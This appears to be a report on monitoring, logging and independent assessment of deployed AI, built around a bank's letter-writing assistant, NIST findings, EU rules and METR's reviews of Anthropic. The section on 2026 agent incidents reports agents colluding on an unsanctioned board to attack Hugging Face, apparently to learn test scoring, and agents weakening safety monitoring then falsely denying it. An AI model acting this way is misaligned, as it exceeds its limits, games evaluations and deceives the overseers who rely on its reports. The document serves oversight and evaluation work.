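A log helps with the June complaint only after the customer has complained. To find failures sooner, the bank has to review the assistant's work regularly, perhaps every week.

A judge model first reads every letter and flags possible false promises, and staff then read whatever it flags. Most flags will be false alarms, because real failures are rare. The judge also checks only for the faults named in its instructions, so it would not flag a letter that was correct but cruel.

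The bank therefore adds a random sample of, say, 300 letters a week, drawn from all letters, whether or not the judge flagged them. If 1% of letters have a serious fault, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance is 26%. Paul and Nandy set their sample size in the same way, based on the change they want to detect and how confident they want to be of detecting it.

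Staff then read the sample using the marking rules from the release test, so the two sets of results are comparable. The bank can check the staff's accuracy by slipping in 20 letters with known faults. If they miss four, the sample probably understates the real failure rate by about a fifth. Reading 300 letters a week at two minutes each takes ten hours, and staff who fall behind will start to skim.

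Next, the bank needs a threshold for acting. Suppose the bank estimated the rate of serious faults at 0.1% in the release test and now wants to know whether it has risen to 1%.

| Faults in 300 letters that trigger action | Weeks with a false alarm, at a true rate of 0.1% | Weeks that trigger action, at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 95% |
| 2 | 4% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 58% |

Two cases in a week is a sensible trigger for false promises. It misses a real rise in one week out of five, but the chance of missing it two weeks running is only 4%. A single case of one customer's balance appearing in another customer's letter should be enough to stop the assistant.

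Organisations should prepare their response before an incident occurs. The bank might have staff approve every letter about missed payments, restore the previous version of the assistant's instructions, or switch the assistant off. It could then use the log to find and repay the affected customers. Finally, the bank adds the customer question that led to the failed letter to its release tests, along with versions about a car loan and an overdraft. It reports these results separately, as it does for its other hand-picked cases.

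Some changes in a deployed system need checking before the next weekly review. Paul and Nandy give the example of a chatbot whose rate of false statements rises from 4% to 9% after its owner rebuilds the document index. The model itself hasn't changed, so rules about new models don't apply. Their framework monitors changes in outputs, documents, instructions and added training, as well as new abilities. The mildest signals start automated tests within four hours, more serious ones add a manual review within 48 hours, and a new ability triggers a complete reassessment.

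The framework found everything a manual expert audit had found on two companies' systems, with about 75% less labour. That is a good reason to automate routine checks, but it doesn't show whether the framework would detect a fault the experts had missed.

### What NIST found missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest account of current practice. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with more than 250 participants, and sorts monitoring into six categories.

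| Category | What the bank would watch | Examples of the problems NIST recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Wrong amounts and false promises | Few reliable answers to compare outputs with; slow decline is hard to detect |
| Operations | Slow replies, dropped calls, failed searches | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand the letters and clerks really review them | Little knowledge of what users intend or how they change their behaviour |
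| Security | Attempts to extract balances | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Notices to callers, forbidden uses | Complicated and changing rules; little tracking of forbidden uses |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers fare worse | No settled measures of benefit; incident records miss widespread harm |

The table lists what practitioners worry about. Rao and colleagues sorted participants' comments and passages from papers into themes, so the report can't show how common each problem is.

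Even a bank's small assistant may have its logs split among several companies. The supplier may hold the model's records, a telephone company the call recordings, and the bank the account history. Unless all three use the same reference number, an investigator has to match the records by time, which is unreliable when hundreds of customers use the assistant in the same minute.

Customer feedback doesn't fill the gaps well. One workshop participant expected automated surveys to draw answers only from "people who are unhappy". Such a survey would probably miss the nine customers who wrongly believe they can skip a payment, because they are happy with their letters until they are charged the fee. The bank's log also doesn't record staff use of AI services through personal accounts.

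Participants also disagreed about, or didn't know, who should monitor, how often, and what to do about strange results. The bank can settle these questions for itself by naming one person to decide whether to stop the assistant, and a deputy for weekends. Its contract with the supplier has to cover the rest, including who investigates when the fault may lie in the model.

### EU logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and check how it is operating. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different rule. Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty. Financial firms keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires.

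These articles apply only to high-risk systems. If the bank lent in the EU, they would cover its loan-scoring system from 2 December 2027. They wouldn't cover an assistant that only answers questions about payments, though it could become high-risk if the bank used it to assess whether customers should get loans.

Six months is also a short time to keep records needed for complaints. If the bank deleted the record of the June letter on 24 December, it couldn't investigate a complaint that arrived in January.

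Article 12 gives a detailed list of fields to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. An international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, should give developers of other systems more detail. According to DIN, the German standards body, it covers common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by June 2026. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was still at the earlier enquiry stage, and neither was final.

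Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, followed a start-up where two developers set up an open-source logging tool in two working days, or about 32 person-hours. The company makes AI tools for industrial training and has about ten people in development and related roles. It chose to prepare for the Act although its products weren't high-risk. The developers hit a technical problem on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a customer's deadline was close.

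The developers wanted the logs anyway, because they had previously relied on customers' descriptions of errors, which were often incomplete. One engineer said that now "we can trace exactly what happened". But the system only partly met Article 12, because it identified the client organisation but not the individual who checked a result. The Act requires identifying that individual only for certain systems, and Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos note that doing so could conflict with staff privacy.

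This is a single case, and Jarvers was the company's own AI governance officer, but 32 hours is a believable amount of time for switching logging on. At ten hours a week, the bank's reviewers would spend more than that in the first month. The company held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it had this logging, so a buyer can't rely on the certificate as evidence that a product keeps adequate logs.

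### What developers learn from real conversations

Large developers store far more conversations than anyone can read. Clio, a tool that Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024, lets staff study them without opening individual chats. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Clio then groups similar summaries, names each group, and discards groups that cover too few people.

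Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations with Claude and found that building web and mobile applications was the most common use, at just over 10%. To test the method, they gave it nearly 20,000 invented chats on known topics, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also exposed a set of accounts that were producing spam, although each of their conversations looked harmless on its own.

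With a similar tool, the bank might find that 3% of its customers were asking about a payment scheme its release tests never covered. But the step that protects privacy also hides rare cases, such as the widow's question about her late husband's loan. Rao and colleagues add, citing Clio's makers, that such analysis can't establish what users intend or what happens to them afterwards, and that its results may not hold for other AI systems.

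Developers also search their logs for deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but outsiders couldn't check this because only Anthropic held the logs. It noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days tracing it and banning accounts. The attackers had split the campaign into tasks that each seemed innocent, so the evidence was in the pattern across many records.

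### Records against privacy

The June record helps the customer get her money back, but anyone who opens it can also see that she lost her job. Removing names doesn't solve this, because times and details of what someone did can be enough to identify them, as Rao and colleagues note. The bank can reduce the risk by storing the text of conversations separately from technical data such as model versions, opening the text only for a complaint or a sampled review, and recording who opened it. It can also delete call recordings earlier than letters, since a voice reveals more about a person and most reviews of calls happen soon afterwards.

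A court order can also override a promise to delete data. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, and in May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The requirement to keep saving new chats ended that September. In November the same judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers in the suit wanted evidence of copied articles, but OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations were irrelevant.

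The publishers couldn't show what ChatGPT had reproduced for its users without seeing its output, but those users weren't part of the dispute and had no reason to expect lawyers to read their messages.

The preservation order didn't cover business customers with "zero data retention" contracts, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or replies once it has answered. Such contracts usually have exceptions, for example where the law requires a copy. They suit a bank, because a court can't order a supplier to hand over letters it never kept. But the supplier then can't look for misuse in past conversations or help investigate an old mistake, so the bank has to rely on its own log. Without one, it would have no record to compare with the customer's copy of a letter.

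### The agent incidents of 2026

Agents need fuller logs than a letter-writing assistant because they act as well as write. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

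Investigators could see the scale of this only by reading many agents' transcripts together. The conclusion about motive is less certain than the counts because investigators have to infer motive from what the agents did and wrote. Kainan and Hershman report that an independent review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an investigator should compare an agent's transcript with records from the systems the agent used. The bank, for example, would check its account database before accepting that the assistant had changed nothing.

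The Hugging Face findings came out within about a month. In other incidents, the people affected found out later. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Logs can help a developer notice a breach sooner, but they don't ensure that the developer tells the victim. The bank should set a notification deadline in its contract, such as 72 hours after the supplier discovers a breach.

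Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI was still adding to the list in October. On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent in a "benign" way, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

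Those two cases are a strong argument for keeping logs where the agent can't reach them, and for not accepting the agent's own account of what it did. The voluntary US guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) similarly includes securing and validating the monitors. Its ten practices run from preparation to public reporting, and include checking containment before restarting an agent. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers.

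The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. If an attacker uses a hostile attachment to trick the bank's assistant into revealing a balance, that isn't a control incident, because the attacker gave the instruction. The bank would record it as a security incident instead, so it wouldn't appear in a count of control incidents.

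Many practical details remain unsettled. A NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 had more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### What incident counts leave out

A failure enters the public record only if someone notices it and someone discloses it, so the number of public reports can rise even as failures become less common. Suppose a developer's agents cause 100 serious failures in a year, and the developer notices 40 and discloses a quarter of those. The public sees 10. The next year the agents improve and cause only 75, but with better monitoring the developer notices 60. If it again discloses a quarter, the public sees 15.

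For the same reason, OpenAI's 19 cases don't show that its agents are worse than those of a competitor that has published two. Calculating a failure rate from these cases would also require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many of those anyone checked.

Companies have reasons not to disclose incidents. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and other developers may decide that publishing less is safer. Participants in NIST's workshops complained of a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one said that the incidents people monitor are "so dependent on news coverage". Rao and colleagues cite research showing that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria.

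News coverage favours failures that are dramatic or easy to see. Researchers could estimate the scale of the Grok image episode because the pictures were on a public network, but nobody outside the bank can sample its letters. A small harm to thousands of people may go unreported because no single case looks like an incident. If customers whose first language isn't English found the assistant's letters slightly harder to follow, some would pay late and blame themselves.

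Incident reports are therefore good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and often of how it happened, but poor evidence of its frequency. The bank can make its own records more useful by counting near-misses, such as a false promise that a clerk caught before the letter went out. It can also record how many letters staff check each week, since ten failures in 300 letters would be alarming but ten in 30,000 would be within the limit the bank set before launch.

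## Outside reviews, pilots and surveys of practice

The bank's staff both test the assistant and decide whether to launch it, and the supplier's staff test a model the supplier wants to sell. An outside assessor has less reason to want a pass, but how much a review adds still depends on what the assessors can see, who pays them and what they may publish.

### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched organisations that used generative applications with specialist testing firms. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of the regulator that wrote the Starter Kit. It says the pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 testers, based in Singapore and eight other places. More than 100 people from ten industries took part (AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable*).

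AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* sets out the rules for the pilot. Each application had to be live or intended to go live, which excluded demonstrations. The testers had to come from outside the organisations that built or ran the application, and they had to test all of it, not just the model inside. Checking that a company followed its own procedures didn't count as a test. The bank's assistant would have qualified for the pilot, but an ISO/IEC 42001 audit of the bank would not have counted as testing it.

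Deployers rarely had suitable test data, which made choosing the tests difficult. People had to write realistic and hostile cases, often with a model's help. Automated judges were necessary because people couldn't read everything, but they needed careful instructions and regular comparison with human verdicts. The organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting results (Singapore Economic Development Board). Shameek Kundu, who led the foundation, said the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust".

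This need for experts makes it harder to keep the test independent. A testing firm may know how to attack a chatbot, but only the bank's staff know which payment holidays its rules allow. If the bank writes the marking rules and supplies all the test letters, the outside firm is mostly just running the bank's own test. As a reasonable compromise, the bank can explain its rules while the testers choose the cases and keep some secret until the assistant has answered.

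The pilot was meant to develop testing norms and a market for outside testing. It wasn't designed to measure whether applications fail less often after an outside test, and its deployers were volunteers, who were probably more careful than average. The AI Verify Foundation planned to add the lessons to its open-source testing tools and had already signed up the first members of another cohort (*What's next?*). The successor programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and also accepts AI agents.

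### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers' claims about catastrophic risk are harder to test than a bank's claims about its letters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an assurance case about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

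METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the work as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review.

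Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability can keep the risk low even if the safeguards are weak, but that argument has to be made again for each stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review corrects the overly favourable view of the monitoring that readers would get from the public report alone, but outsiders can't examine the examples to decide whether they agree.

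METR had made similar criticisms before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible. But it found several of the supporting claims weak, and worried that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but such evidence isn't available before release. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was blunter, concluding that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

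An assurance case can have a true claim and a poor argument, and METR's reviews are more informative about the argument. A buyer who reads only that "METR agreed the risk was low" would miss most of what they found. METR also reviewed only some sections. Its October review didn't cover the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web thought contained the report's most serious matter. According to The Next Web's headline, Anthropic had processed 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off.

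### More access, more redactions

METR soon got much better access under an arrangement announced on 15 October. Six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of the company's own risk teams, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious users or competitors. Outside evaluators can see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions about it.

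The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For this review, METR saw a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data.

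METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

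The October review, based on one document, had no redactions, although Anthropic had the right to veto it. The November assessment drew on far more evidence, but some of that evidence was redacted, so readers have to take more of the assessment on trust. This matters because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

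OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The two companies' terms differ most on access.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff; Anthropic has committed to ongoing access | Apollo Research: six people for four months; Transluce: a six-week pilot |
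| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | A scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redactions | Preset categories of sensitive information; Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information |
| Independence | Evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially | Disclosure of conflicts, and cooling-off periods |

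Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the scoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader plan to look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn how its access was restricted.

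OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, whom OpenAI had admitted voluntarily, but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

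Evaluators working inside a developer can find problems that a test of the finished model can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the Hugging Face break-in as an example, because the problem arose long before release. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it does the kind of work it recommends, but its example is good. Embedded evaluators are less useful to the bank, whose worst letter came from an old policy document in its own files.

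### Can an invited assessor be independent?

Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is reasonable for access but weak for authority. A bank examiner's powers come from law and the bank can't ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR has access only as long as Anthropic consents.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic to restrain it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw.

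METR's record is some evidence that Anthropic hasn't captured it. METR has repeatedly published criticism of the company, including in October, when Anthropic could have blocked publication. But in every review except that of the February report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from current models was low or very low. In the February review, it found the support for that claim inadequate. Nobody yet knows what either side would do if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

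### What organisations say and what outsiders find

Assessors have examined only a handful of companies closely. Most information about ordinary practice comes from surveys, which record what people say they do. In the UK government's 2026 research on business use of AI, based on 3,503 interviews, 32% of businesses reported using AI. Sampling error is only about 1.5 percentage points either way, but the survey may miss some use, because a manager may answer "no" while staff use a chatbot through personal accounts.

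Answers to questions about checking output depend more on wording. In July 2024 the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people about their organisations' use of AI. Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said employees reviewed all of its content before use, and about as many said employees checked a fifth of it or less. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries about their own behaviour. About two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

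These results are compatible, because someone who checks nearly every letter can still have relied on an unchecked one. The employees' answers are probably more accurate about careless use, since people have little reason to invent their own faults and managers may not know what their staff do. Both surveys are old for this technology. Neither establishes what a check involved, so the clerk who approved the bank's letter after nine seconds could honestly have said that staff review everything.

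A 2021 New York City law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. Researchers led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the other 373 may be exempt, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law.

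The state comptroller's auditors reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

The broadest comparison of developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers publish each year. In the December 2025 edition, 13 developers averaged about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall is partly due to new criteria and newly included companies. Like the grades for training-data summaries, these scores measure how much a developer discloses, so a company could score well by fully describing poor practices.

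### Should the law require outside assessment?

Supporters of compulsory assessment start from the conflict of interest developers have when they test their own systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessors could reduce such conflicts and bring a wider range of expertise. Voluntary schemes also tend to miss the companies that most need checking, because a developer with something to hide won't invite outside assessors. Apollo Research and others who favour embedded evaluators say that, for a good assessment, evaluators need the same access as employees and must start well before release.

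Others fear that a legal requirement would produce certificates without much scrutiny. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, shares some of the supporters' aims but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". It cites the New York law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. By this standard, a good assessment covers the harms that matter most to the people affected, even when those harms are hard to measure, so an audit of the bank's assistant that counted spelling mistakes but skipped false promises would fail.

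Some of the doubt is scientific. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" things that no one can yet measure. Companies don't make standard claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have the evidence in public, where other researchers can challenge an assessor's judgment. On this view, the redactions in METR's November assessment are a serious drawback, however careful METR was. The objection is weaker for the bank's letters, because an assessor can define a false promise and count how many there are.

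A third group worries about cost and entrenchment. A £200,000 assessment would be a minor expense for a large bank but could equal several salaries at a ten-person start-up. If only large companies can afford to comply with a rule requiring assessments, the rule protects them from competition. This worry helped to defeat a 2024 Californian bill requiring yearly independent audits. Meta and many start-up investors opposed the bill, although it applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. The law that California passed in 2025 doesn't require audits. These critics want assessments that are cheap to repeat, proportionate to the danger, and accepted by every regulator, so that a company needs only one.

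There is also a shortage of assessors. DSIT estimated that the UK's assurance market had more than 524 companies and was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but independent third-party firms made up only a small part of it. In its 2025 roadmap, written under the previous government, DSIT preferred to build up the profession first, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. A legal duty introduced before there were enough qualified assessors would push companies to use whoever was available.

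The EU's code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, so the AI Office has to decide who qualifies. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a July 2026 workshop about a planned system for scoring evaluators. The Office considers a good evaluator to be one who has expertise in the particular risk, knows how to test models, and is free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The 19 organisations that took part broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for clearer criteria, including on financial and management independence. The Office chose them for their experience in evaluating models, so some were probably commenting on rules that would later apply to them.

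It is hard to find evaluators who are both skilled and independent. People who know how to test a leading model have often worked for a developer, been paid by one or have friends there, while someone from outside the industry may not recognise a badly run test. Very strict independence rules could therefore leave too few skilled evaluators, and lax rules would confirm critics' fears of capture. Disclosing ties, limiting how long one firm can assess the same developer, and paying evaluators through a common fund would reduce the problem without excluding everyone with relevant experience.

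The case for requiring outside reviews by law is strongest where a failure could harm many people outside the company and assessors already have a workable test, as they do for cloned voices or insecure code. For loss of control, a pass-or-fail certificate would suggest more certainty than the methods can support. A law could instead require developers to give qualified assessors access, bar developers from vetoing findings or ending access in retaliation, and let a regulator settle disputes over redactions.
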